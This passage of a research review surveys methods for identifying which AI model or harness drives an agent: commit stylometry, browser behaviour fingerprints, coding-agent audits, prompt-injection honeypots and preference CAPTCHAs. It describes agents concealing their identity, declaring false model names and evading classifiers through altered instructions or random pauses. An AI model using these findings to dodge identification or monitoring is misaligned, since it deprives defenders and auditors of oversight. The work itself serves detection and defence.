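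Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), measured how much the explicit signs contribute. Removing trailers, links, template text and product names lowered the weighted F1 only from 0.973 to 0.947, but it lowered the F1 for Claude Code from 0.717 to 0.446. The 0.717 score was partly circular, because the dataset's creators had used the same trailer to identify Claude Code's pull requests.

Removing the signs also corrected a mistake in the earlier study, which had described Codex as writing unusually detailed, multi-line commit messages because the share of multi-line messages was the most useful feature for recognising it. Codex actually stood out for writing very short messages, with a median of 35 characters. The feature's importance score didn't show whether Codex wrote multi-line messages more or less often than other products. Trailers added to the confusion by making one-line messages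 from other products look longer.

Even after this cleaning, the text and code may still reflect the product, because a harness can instruct any model to write long commit messages or begin with a plan. Researchers could test for this by running one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness, then checking whether the classifier's answers change with the model or with the harness.

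The code itself helped surprisingly little. On a more balanced sample, Ghaleb got an F1 of 0.890 from descriptions and commit messages, but only 0.589 from the added code. That is far below the 95% for complete C programs, though the test may understate how useful code can be, since it used only the first 4,000 characters and a general-purpose code model without further training.

The method transferred fairly well to new repositories, with a weighted F1 of 0.900, and to later pull requests, with 0.933. Results were worse for rare products such as Claude Code, whose score on later pull requests was 0.43.

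### Was it an agent at all?

All of these tests of pull requests assume that an agent wrote the text. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell agent commits from human ones, using 7.8 million commits with the signatures masked. Given one of each from the same period, the best detector rated the agent's commit as more likely to be agent-written about 86% of the time.

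That is less useful than it sounds, because only 5.9% of the commits came from agents. Of 10,000 commits, about 590 would be by agents, and the detector would flag roughly 880, but only about 290 of those flags would be correct. On a smaller sample, gpt-6-sol, a current OpenAI model, did about as well as the trained detectors when the team simply asked it to judge.

Most of the signal came from length. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working on the same projects. Among commits of similar size, the best detector's ranking accuracy for Claude Code fell from 86% to 60%, where 50% is chance. Templates also mattered. A detector trained in June 2025 got steadily worse at spotting Copilot as fewer Copilot commits carried the usual template, then improved without retraining when the template became common again.

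Models are harder to identify when human and AI work are mixed. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 5% of pull requests that the dataset labelled as human. A classifier trained on such data learns from some wrong labels, and a commit with two authors may have no single correct label. Deliberately disguising the text or code lowers accuracy further.

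### Moltbook, the hard case

Moltbook, the social network for agents, seems an obvious place to use stylometry because its agents write a great deal of public text. It had 2,852,409 registered agents on 3 March 2026, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026), but far fewer take part. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) counted 175,021 agents in ten weeks of posts and comments.

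It is hard to find out which model wrote an agent's text or code. Li and colleagues explain that an agent may use more than one model, and that its configuration files are on private machines and can't be read from Moltbook. An unusual style could therefore come from the model or from a persona that the agent's owner wrote.

There is some evidence that a model's style remains recognizable under simple instructions. When Sun and colleagues told four open-weight models to answer in at most 100 words, accuracy in identifying them fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. But every model received the same instruction, whereas each operator on Moltbook can write a different one. A persona that swears or speaks in riddles changes the model's word choice, which provides much of the signal for identifying it.

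The platform also influences the writing. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow it. Daily posts halved after the checklist was redesigned in March 2026. An analyst who saw only the posts might have attributed the change to a new model. People can also write posts themselves, because registering an agent takes a single API request followed by a human's confirmation, and nothing in a post proves that a model composed it.

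These three studies looked at topics, recommendations and social behaviour, none of which requires knowing the model. A sound attribution study would need posts whose served model is known from logs. Researchers could get these from volunteers or by running their own agents. They would have to pair each model with many personas and each persona with several models; otherwise the classifier might learn to recognise the personas rather than the models.

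The test posts should come from owners whose posts are not in the training data. Soon after Moltbook opened, owners had 88 accounts each on average. If an owner gave all 88 the same persona and model, a random split would put near-copies in both sets and make the classifier seem much more accurate than it was. The test should also include later posts, text from models that are not in the training data, and text by people and simple scripts, to measure how often the classifier wrongly attributes text to a model in its training data.

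Combining many posts from one account would help with short texts, but only while the account keeps the same model, and MJ Rathbun's account did not. Even a classifier that passed all these tests would make some mistakes, and anyone estimating each model's share of Moltbook would have to correct for them.

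## Identifying models from clicks, timing and commands

Many agents write almost nothing on the sites they visit. An agent that compares prices may type only a search term, which is too short for a test of writing style. But it still has to connect to the site, load pages and click, and the site can record all of this.

### What a visited site records

A website can start recording an agent's visit before any page loads. To set up an encrypted connection under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the agent's browser sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. Sites often condense this message into a short code called JA4. The browser then sends an HTTP request, with headers that include details such as the browser's name and preferred language. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read the screen size and log each click, keypress, scroll and mouse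 movement to the millisecond. The site can't observe the agent's traffic with its model's provider, which uses a separate connection.

| What the site records | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|
| Internet address | Where the agent runs |
| TLS and HTTP settings | The browser, its version and the machine |
| Headers | The browser and the harness |
| Screen size, processor cores, permissions | The machine and the harness's settings |
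| Mouse paths and keypresses | Mostly the harness |
| Which links and buttons the agent uses, and in what order | The model, its instructions and the task, within the actions the harness allows |
| Intervals between actions | The model, the provider's hardware, the network and the harness |

An agent's network connection is almost useless for identifying its model. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents, several with more than one model, and found that the choice of model had no significant effect on the connection's JA4 code.

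Actions are harder to attribute to either the model or the harness, because the model chooses what to do and the harness does it. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that AutoGen and Skyvern filled in forms with almost no keypresses. Their harnesses put the text straight into the field, while the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents typed it one character at a time. A form filled in without keypresses is therefore evidence about the harness, even though a model chose the words.

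### Recognising the product

Kang and colleagues sent each of six agent products through seven test pages 30 times. They also sent 30 people and three traditional web crawlers through the pages. A classifier using only TLS features was 76.7% accurate. Its accuracy was 82.0% with headers, 85.7% with request timing, and 100% with clicks, keypresses and other behaviour.

Three of the six products (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier still told them apart every time, so it must have relied on differences between the harnesses. Each of the other three ran its own company's model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the product from that of the model. It also can't show whether the classifier would detect a switch from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude in Browser Use. Kang and colleagues write that they kept the model fixed "to fingerprint agents,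 not models".

Even for products, 100% is probably optimistic, because every run used the same prompt on the same pages. Four of the products also skipped the last test scenario in all 30 runs, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, so part of its success may be specific to this site.

Fayolle and colleagues got a similar result from 1,370 visits by agents, people and browser automation tools. Their classifier was 59.6% accurate with internet addresses, 45.4% with JA4 codes, 93.1% with browser attributes and 99.3% with everything combined. Agents that run in a company's cloud were the easiest to recognise. For example, ChatGPT agent, which also identifies itself in signed requests, always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Agents that run on the user's own machine were harder to recognise because they often share a JA4 code with the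 browser the user runs by hand. "Stealth" modes often made agents easier to spot because they produced odd combinations of settings.

These are also product labels, but one of the team's observations concerns models. The browser extension Claude for Chrome passed a particular CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on Claude Opus 4.5 it found the right place to click and failed to click it. A model classifier needs differences like this, although one CAPTCHA is very thin evidence.

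*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of seven browsing agents, found that browser attributes are of limited use for telling agents apart when several use the same browser, but that typing, scrolling and mouse movements still distinguish them. Its classes are also products rather than models. Identifying the product is still useful because it often reveals the harness, as honeypots can, and a model classifier needs that information.

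### Recognising the model inside one harness

To isolate the model's effect, researchers have to change the model while keeping the harness fixed. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Known By Their Actions* with 14 models and Midscene.js, a harness that sends screenshots to the model and carries out the clicks and keypresses it outputs.

Each model attempted 1,050 tasks from four sets on the live Wikipedia and Amazon sites. 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES contain questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages, and WebShop and DeepShop contain descriptions of products to find on Amazon. A script in each page recorded the agent's actions. The team reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the number of clicks, the average time between events, the scroll depth and the spread of click positions. They trained several classifiers on half of the tasks, used a quarter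 for tuning and tested on the rest. The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones.

The team reported F1 scores, for which the formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 75 test sessions come from model A, and the classifier labels 90 sessions as A, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 60/90, or 0.67, and recall is 60/75, or 0.80, so the F1 for model A is 0.73. The XGBoost results, in per cent, with the macro F1 taken over all 14 models, were:

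| Task set | Macro F1 | Highest | Lowest | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | 79.4 | 96.1 (Seed-2.0-Lite) | 63.7 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 91.5 | 70.5 | 65.2 |
| FRAMES | 75.3 | 97.4 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 52.7 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | 74.2 | 93.4 (Seed-2.0-Lite) | 45.4 (GLM-4.6V-Flash) | 68.8 | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| DeepShop | 72.6 | 87.7 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 57.6 (Gemma-4-26B) | 68.3 | 75.0 | 59.5 |

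The average scores are between 73% and 79%, while guessing would give about 7%, so the models clearly behave differently. The paper's headline figure, "up to 96%", is the score for one model on one task set. One passage mistakenly calls it a macro F1, which is an average across all the models.

These scores also depend on long visits. With the first 10 events of a session, the average macro F1 was 0.27. It rose to 0.56 with 50 events and 0.72 with 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. An agent that opens a page, fills in one form and leaves may not produce enough events to identify its model.

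The most useful features were about timing, such as how much the gaps between actions varied, so the classifier may have been recognising the computers behind each model. To check, the team ran three open-weight models under two serving programs (the software that runs a model and returns its output). A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other still had a macro F1 of 0.83 to 0.84. Without any timing features it scored 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.33 for guessing, so the signal isn't only speed. However, the team didn't vary the hardware or its location, and a model served by a different provider could have quite different timing.

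An agent's instructions also affect how well a classifier can identify its model. In a test with four models, the team told every agent to run one short search, go through the results in order, and check each product page. The macro F1 of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions fell from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining on sessions with the new instructions raised it to 0.955. Adding random pauses between actions also caused a sharp drop, followed by a large recovery after retraining. An operator therefore can't rely on either method to hide a model from a site that has matching training data. But a site usually won't have such data for an unfamiliar agent, because it doesn't know the agent's instructions.

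### Models missing from the list

All of these scores come from closed-set tests. For the open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on 13 of the 14 models, then tested how well it separated sessions by the 14th from sessions by the known models. They repeated this with each model left out in turn.

The measure here is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen session from the unknown model gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen session from a known model. If two known sessions score 0.2 and 0.4 and two unknown ones score 0.3 and 0.9, the unknown session scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

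Most models scored above 0.60, which isn't much. At 0.60, when the classifier compares a session from a listed model with one from an unlisted model, it picks the wrong one as unlisted in about four pairs out of ten. The best score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when it was on the list, but when it was left out, it scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four task sets. On those sets, its sessions tended to look more familiar than those of the models the classifier had trained on. A classifier can therefore identify a model accurately when it is on the list and still fail to detect when it is missing.

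### A change of harness

The most serious limitation appeared when the team repeated the experiment with a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's HTML as well as screenshots. They used six models, so random guessing would score about 0.167.

| Training sessions | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
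| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

The ranges are macro F1 scores on 2WikiMultiHop and WebShop. A classifier that worked well on one harness was no better than guessing on the other, even with the same models and tasks.

Suppose, for example, that in one harness model A pauses for four seconds between clicks and model B for seven. A second harness takes three seconds longer to prepare each page, so there A pauses for seven seconds and B for ten. A classifier trained in the first harness will label A's sessions in the second as B's. The harness also determines which actions are available, so features such as the ratio of scrolls to clicks can shift too.

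Training on both harnesses brought macro F1 back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. This is useful to a site that knows which harnesses its visitors use, but the test sessions came from the same two harnesses, so the result doesn't show that training on more than one harness helps with a third harness.

A site might instead work in two steps, first recognising the harness and then applying a classifier trained only on that harness. Kang and colleagues recognised the Browser Use harness from its headers with an F1 of 1.000, and Lugoloobi and colleagues told six models apart inside it with a macro F1 of about 0.80. The two experiments used different sites and tasks, so the accuracy of the two steps combined is unknown.

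Collecting data would take most of the time and money. Retraining the classifier takes about three seconds, but collecting the original sessions took around three days and cost $2,890 for the models that the team reached through APIs. Every new pairing of a model and a harness needs its own sessions, and 14 models in ten harnesses would make 140 pairings.

Classifiers also did worse when the task changed. Those trained on one Wikipedia task set and tested on the other had macro F1 scores of 41% and 50%, and the same test with the two Amazon sets gave 53% and 56%. The score for Qwen3.5-27B was 97.4% on FRAMES but fell below 2% in both directions between the Wikipedia sets. Training on both task sets from a site brought the averages back up to between 71% and 81%, but classifiers trained on one site and tested on the other scored only 26% to 30%.

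### Commands run by coding agents

Agents that write code leave commands and file edits instead of clicks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten agents and found that they could be identified by their working habits. Similar or distilled models had closer habits than their benchmark scores would suggest, so a distilled copy could be mistaken for the original here too. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Agent trajectories as programs* also found that one model's habits can differ substantially between harnesses, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to web browsing.

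### Audits, where the investigator sets the task

Much of this uncertainty disappears if the investigator can choose the harness and the task. Wang, Xie and colleagues designed their method, LIDAR, for someone who runs a coding agent on their own machine and wants to check which model the remote service is supplying. The investigator gives the agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions:

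- Fix a bug. In one version the instructions also require the agent to run the tests before it finishes. The other leaves this to the agent.
- Run the tests, fix a bug and confirm that the tests pass. In one version the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the investigator records whether the agent simply tries again or looks for a cause.
- Change how a program handles usernames, which must become lower case. In one version an outdated test requires the program to preserve capitals. The agent can follow the instructions or give in to the test.

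The models differ visibly even on the first job. In one round, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 numbers and compares them with those from 15 earlier sets of runs for each candidate model.

LIDAR picked the right model from 24 candidates, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 91.39% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 96.30% in mini-swe-agent and 98.89% in OpenHands. Each harness had its own reference runs. In a smaller test with six models, hidden instructions to conceal the model's identity made little difference. Accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent.

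The team also ran an open-set test, with 16 models on the list and four others from the same families left off. LIDAR identified the correct model for 71% to 76% of the samples from listed models, and wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of the samples from unlisted models to a listed one. Its balanced accuracy was about 80%, which is the average of the share of listed samples it identified correctly and the share of unlisted samples it rejected. LLMmap, the question-based tool from the study of shadow APIs, attributed at least 90% of the unlisted samples to a listed model.

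*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies models by provoking errors. The auditor tells the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool's input. Models split text into tokens in different ways, and some garble the string, for instance by adding a space. The tool rejects the garbled input, the agent tries to repair it, and the auditor compares the series of repairs with those of known models.

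AgentTrace identified six models 96.0% of the time with 50 such strings and 65.2% of the time with one, even though all the substitutes had instructions to pose as GPT-4o. The repairs were essential for telling related models apart. Llama-3 8B and 70B split text identically, so the first error couldn't separate them, but adding the repairs raised accuracy for that pair to 93.0%. The models were all old, such as GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5. Newer models may copy awkward strings more reliably, which would leave fewer errors to compare.

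Both methods suit a customer or regulator who can give the agent tasks. A website owner can't ask a visiting agent to fix three bugs or copy 50 strings. A code maintainer who receives a pull request sees only the finished change, not the failed tests and retries that led to it.

### A test for use on unknown agents

Before anyone uses one of these methods on a stranger's agent, it should pass a test with a harness, a task and a model that were all absent from its training data. The three should be new at the same time, because a real visitor may be unfamiliar in every respect. The agents should also have instructions from many different operators, and the method must be able to answer "unknown". None of the three methods for identifying models has passed such a test:

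| Method | Unseen harness | Unseen task | Unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser actions (*Known By Their Actions*) | Fell to chance | Large drop, and a larger one on a new site | Weak, and worse than chance for some models |
| LIDAR | Not tested | Not tested, as the investigator always sets the same jobs | About 80% balanced accuracy |
| AgentTrace | Not tested | New strings only | Not tested |

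The result should include the number of wrong names as well as the accuracy, because a method with high accuracy can still give many wrong names when most agents run on unlisted models. If a method with LIDAR's average error rates were used on 1,000 agents, only 100 of which ran on a listed model, it would correctly name about 73 of those 100. It would also give a listed name to about 117 of the other 900, so fewer than four in ten of the names it gave would be right.

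## Honeypots and challenge questions that reveal the model

LIDAR and AgentTrace require questioning the agent or giving it test jobs, which a defender whose server is under attack can't do. But the defender controls what the agent finds on the server. If the agent has to fill in a form to get a password, the defender can choose what goes on the form.

A honeypot is a decoy computer, service or file that looks valuable but has no legitimate users, so anyone who touches it is suspect. In a report on detecting AI-driven cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Investigators have sometimes identified an attacker's AI model from logs the attacker left exposed, but a honeypot lets a defender gather evidence even when the attacker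 exposes no logs.

### An early honeypot for AI agents

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that accepts logins over SSH, the standard way of running commands on a remote machine. Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, an existing honeypot program, by adding instructions for language models to its welcome message, the output of common commands and some files. This technique, called prompt injection, means putting text where a model will read it as data and hoping that the model will obey it as an instruction.

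An ordinary attack script can't understand such text, so a visitor who followed its instructions was either an agent or a person. Response time helped to distinguish them, because the team's own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read the instructions and type an answer.

The team put the server on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it sensitive-sounding domain names and listed it on search engines that hackers use. The counts grew as follows:

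| Date | Attempts | Followed the injected instruction | Also replied fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not stated |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The December figures come from the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and the latest figures come from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project's first three months, put agents at about 0.0001% of attacks.

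That percentage counts attempts, not attackers. One address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts, whereas an agent that gets in on its first try may add only one. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, and two of those produced eight detections, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents. However, the honeypot would miss any agent that ignored the injected text. The 1.7-second limit came from agents built on a 2024 model, and an agent that reasons at length before each command could easily be slower.

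The honeypot could detect some agents but didn't identify their models. Visitors that followed the first instruction received a second one to reveal their system prompt, which might have contained a model name. This second step failed in the fast session that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail.

### A service that requires a model name

Two years later, asking for the model's name by prompt injection worked no better. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) put an injected request for the agent's model on a decoy server and had agents running on five models attack it. In 30 runs, no agent gave its own model's name. Every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and many then called the server a honeypot.

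The team then made the name a required field in the connection process. Agents gave their own model's name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the field as hostile during the attack.

The resulting system is called Shibboleth, after the biblical password whose pronunciation gave away where a speaker came from. One of its traps is a fake MCP server that seems to hold keys and passwords for electricity substations. It works like this:

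1. The agent tries to connect. The server refuses to open a session until the agent names the model that will handle the server's requests. The field looks plausible because MCP has a real, optional feature that lets a server ask the client's model to write something.
2. The server rejects names that are badly formed, obviously invented or known to belong to retired models. It explains what the field means but gives no example, because agents copy examples.
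3. Once connected, the agent asks for a substation's keys. The server first requires three short pieces of writing: a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Each must have at least 80 characters, and the agent can't submit the same text twice.
4. After accepting the third piece, the server releases the keys. The defender now has a declared name and several samples of the model's writing.

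Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models in up to four harnesses, with six runs for each pairing and seven kinds of attack, such as stealing data or getting in quietly. They used two other traps that require a model name. One is a change-approval desk that uses A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and the other is an SSH server that collects no prose. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the method identified the right model. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

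| Evidence | MCP server | A2A desk | SSH server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing, with familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% | – |
| Writing, with a new task | 36% | 54% | – |
| Writing, with a new harness | 41% | 51% | – |
| Name and writing together | 90–91% | 92% | – |

The results for declared names are surprisingly good, given that models asked for their names through an API gave the exact one only 8% of the time. These agents probably did better because they could look the name up. The server requested the name in the form the provider uses for routing, and some agents replied with a full OpenRouter identifier, which a model could find in its harness's settings or instructions but is unlikely to have learned in training. If the agents did look the name up, the method depends on the harness making it available.

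Most of the strongest closed models refused the attack tasks, so the team left them out. It included Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security work. The results therefore provide little evidence about attackers who have found a way around those refusals.

### Why agents give false names

In 32% of runs across the three traps, the agent declared at least one false name, and in 25% it declared both a true name and a false one. Agents seem to treat the field as another obstacle and try values that might be accepted. Thirteen of the 15 models declared at least once that they were an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 gave the name GPT-4o, probably for the same reasons that models get their own names wrong in chat. The traps also encourage repeated attempts, because they reject some names and the SSH server rejects the first two complete declarations regardless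 of content.

One agent running on Grok 4.6 connected 123 times under 69 names. It called itself GPT-4o at the start and end, and gave its true name once, about three minutes into the attack.

The team picks the first valid name. A name is valid if it has the right format, refers to an actual model and isn't on a list of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. In one run, an agent on Claude Sonnet 5 gave six retired model names, then its own, then another retired one. This rule skips the first six and picks the seventh.

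Taking the first name, valid or not, would have been right in 76% of runs. The rule was right in 89%, which was all but one of the runs in which the true name appeared. It works because only about 1% of declarations named another model in the test. Another 18% named a retired model, and 25% were placeholders.

The list needs regular updates, since later models will falsely give the names of today's models. It also fails for agents that run on old models. An agent that actually runs on GPT-4o would have its true name rejected, and might then give a false one that passes.

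### Comparing the writing with stored templates

When there is no valid name, Shibboleth uses the agent's writing. The method resembles the stylometry used on chat models, but comparison is easier because the trap gets every agent to write the same kinds of document.

The program breaks each text into sequences of two to five characters within words. "Log" contains "lo", "og" and "log". It counts the sequences, applies TF-IDF weights and averages the results over everything the agent wrote to produce the agent's fingerprint, a long list of numbers. Each known model has a template, which is the average fingerprint from several earlier attacks. The program subtracts the overall average from both the fingerprint and the templates, so that features common to all models cancel out, and picks the template with the highest cosine similarity to the fingerprint. Cosine similarity measures how closely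 two lists match in their pattern of high and low values, regardless of the overall size of the numbers.

Adding a new model takes only a few sample attacks, with no retraining. But like LLMmap, the program can identify only models it has on file, whereas a declared name can reveal a model the defender has never tested.

Analyzing agents' writing adds only two or three percentage points of accuracy when they are free to give their real names, but it helps more when they aren't. In a test of six models instructed to conceal their identity, accuracy from the models' own declarations fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. An earlier system called Trace identified the right model family from shell commands on a honeypot in 98% of sessions, but only among seven models in one scenario.

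### Probing the harness

A defender may also want to know the harness, partly because a classifier trained on one harness can fail completely on another. The model writes the text, so the text reveals little about the harness. Pasquini and colleagues therefore based a fourth trap on three things the harness normally controls.

The first is what the harness hides from the model. Some harnesses mask passwords in the output of a tool before passing it on. The trap is a fake system for updating a fleet of computers, and its log contains three leaked credentials. Two of them are signed login codes, which differ in their number of parts. The four harnesses show them to the model as follows:

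| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part login code | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part login code | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

The agent needs one of these credentials to continue. If it sends back the complete three-part code, the harness must be OpenCode or Claude Code. If it sends a shortened version, the characters marking the missing part can show whether the harness is Hermes Agent or OpenClaw.

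The second is how long the harness waits for a slow command. The trap holds one request for 150 seconds before answering. Some harnesses end the command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the first is still waiting. A connection that closes after 30 seconds points to one harness, and new activity after 60 seconds points to another.

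The third is whether the harness runs several tool calls at once. The agent has to check several failed computers, and the trap takes a second or two to answer each check. If the checks overlap, the harness runs calls in parallel. If each check starts only after the previous answer, the harness probably runs calls one at a time, although the model may have requested them that way.

Each observation rules out some harnesses, and the program keeps those that fit everything it has seen. It named the right harness in 92% of runs, and accuracy ranged from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of runs, the program had evidence that the model couldn't have produced itself, and its answers were always right. In another 47%, it relied on weaker evidence, such as the order of the checks. Three of the six errors came from sessions of four to six requests, which were too short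 for the program to give any answer.

The team wrote these rules before the test, from the default settings of about twenty harnesses. The program can therefore recognise some harnesses that have never attacked the trap, but a software update that changes a time limit could make a rule wrong. Claude Code and Opus 5 ran only with each other, so some of what looked like the harness's behaviour may have been the model's.

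### What the live traps have caught

Pasquini and colleagues have put some of their traps on the internet and recorded real attack attempts. In one attempt, the trap identified the attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which had been used in their experiments.

The case suggests that requiring a name can reveal attackers the designers hadn't anticipated. It doesn't confirm that the answer was right, because nobody outside the attack knows which model was running. The accuracy of about 90% comes from attacks that the researchers staged, so it may not hold for a stranger using a different model. Pasquini and colleagues describe the findings as sparse and give no breakdown by model, so we can't yet tell from the deployment which models attackers use most.

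### Questions without right answers

Most agents that visit a website aren't attacking it, so a fake server full of passwords won't attract them. CAPTA, built by Yan and colleagues, instead uses the CAPTCHA, which ordinary agents do encounter. The site replaces the usual puzzle with a few multiple-choice questions about preferences, such as choosing a colour of the rainbow. Asked 20 times each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue.

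A question's wording strongly affects whether it can tell models apart. When asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, four models chose the lion every time. When asked simply to choose one African animal, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, Claude Sonnet 5 usually chose the elephant, Gemini 3.7 Flash usually chose the zebra, and only Kimi K2.6 stayed with the lion.

Removing an answer that several models favor can make a question better at telling them apart. Four models all picked the same token for a board game, but their choices differed almost completely once it was no longer an option. Yan and colleagues automated this by having a language model decide which options to remove from 30 questions. In tests on seven models, this raised the average accuracy of identifying a model using a single question from 47.2% to 67.2%.

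Next, the team put each question to every candidate model about 50 times and stored how often it chose each option. The estimated probability that a model will choose an option is:

(times it chose that option + 1) / (times asked + number of options)

Adding the 1 is called smoothing. Without it, an option that a model had never chosen would have a probability of zero, and a single unusual answer would rule out the right model.

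To identify an agent, the site looks up how likely each model is to give each of the agent's answers. Multiplying these probabilities for a given model gives the probability that it would produce the whole set, assuming that its answers are independent of each other. Computers handle very small products badly, so CAPTA adds the logarithms instead, which ranks the models in the same order. The model with the highest total is the best match.

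This example uses invented figures for two models and three questions. Each question has four options, and each model has answered each question 16 times, so every denominator is 20.

| Agent's answer | Times A chose it | Probability for A | Log for A | Times B chose it | Probability for B | Log for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 15 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 3 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Giraffe | 5 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 11 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
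| Cone | 7 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Total | | | −2.34 | | | −5.12 |

Model A has the higher total, even though the giraffe was more typical of B. The original probabilities multiply to 0.096 for A and 0.006 for B, so these answers are 16 times more probable if A runs the agent, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

The chance that this agent ran on A also depends on how common each model is among the site's visitors. It would be 94% if A and B were equally common, but 64% if B were nine times as common as A. CAPTA's ranking treats every candidate as equally likely to begin with.

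### How well the questions work

Using 10 questions to distinguish among 25 models, CAPTA picked the right model 99.0% of the time on average, compared with 4% for random guessing. With five questions, it was right 91.7% of the time. Some closely related models were harder to tell apart. With 10 questions, for instance, CAPTA mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6% of cases. It needed 21 questions to reach 99% for every model.

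In that test, the models answered through their APIs under the same conditions the team had used to collect the stored frequencies. A more realistic test ran seven of the models in four harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Cline and DeepSeek Harness. The agents came across the questions while looking up the weather. Average accuracy was 94.1% with one answer to each of 10 questions, and 99.7% with three answers to each.

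Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1% with 10 answers and 96.5% with 30. OpenClaw warns the model that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues think the warning may have changed its choices. The task can also affect individual answers. When asked to choose a museum exhibit, MiniMax M3 often chose a dinosaur, but nearly always chose something related to space when it was looking up flights. Even so, accuracy with answer frequencies from a neutral task averaged 99.1% for weather requests and 98.9% for flights.

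The 99.7% figure is less precise than it looks because the team collected 50 answers from each pairing of model and harness, then repeatedly drew samples from those same answers. The test also had only seven candidates. A real site would have more, and it would need to know that three visits came from the same agent and that the agent hadn't changed models in between. If the harness gave the questions to a helper model, CAPTA would identify the helper.

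To allow for unknown models, Yan and colleagues added a threshold for rejecting poor matches. A stricter threshold catches more unknown models but rejects more known ones. In the test below, CAPTA had stored frequencies for 20 models but not for another five, and each agent answered 30 questions. The last column applies the results to a hypothetical site where 100 of 1,000 visiting agents run on known models.

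| Target for wrongly rejecting known models | Known models correctly named | Unknown models rejected | Right and wrong names among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6% | 79.7% | 99 right, 183 wrong |
| 5% | 94.7% | 89.9% | 95 right, 91 wrong |
| 10% | 89.8% | 94.5% | 90 right, 50 wrong |

With the loosest threshold, that site would name nearly every known model correctly, but almost two-thirds of the names it gave would be wrong. With the strictest, it would miss ten of the 100 known agents, but most of the names it gave would be right. A site with many unfamiliar visitors should therefore use a stricter threshold, even though it will miss more known agents. The test didn't include people, who might also answer the questions and be misidentified as a model.

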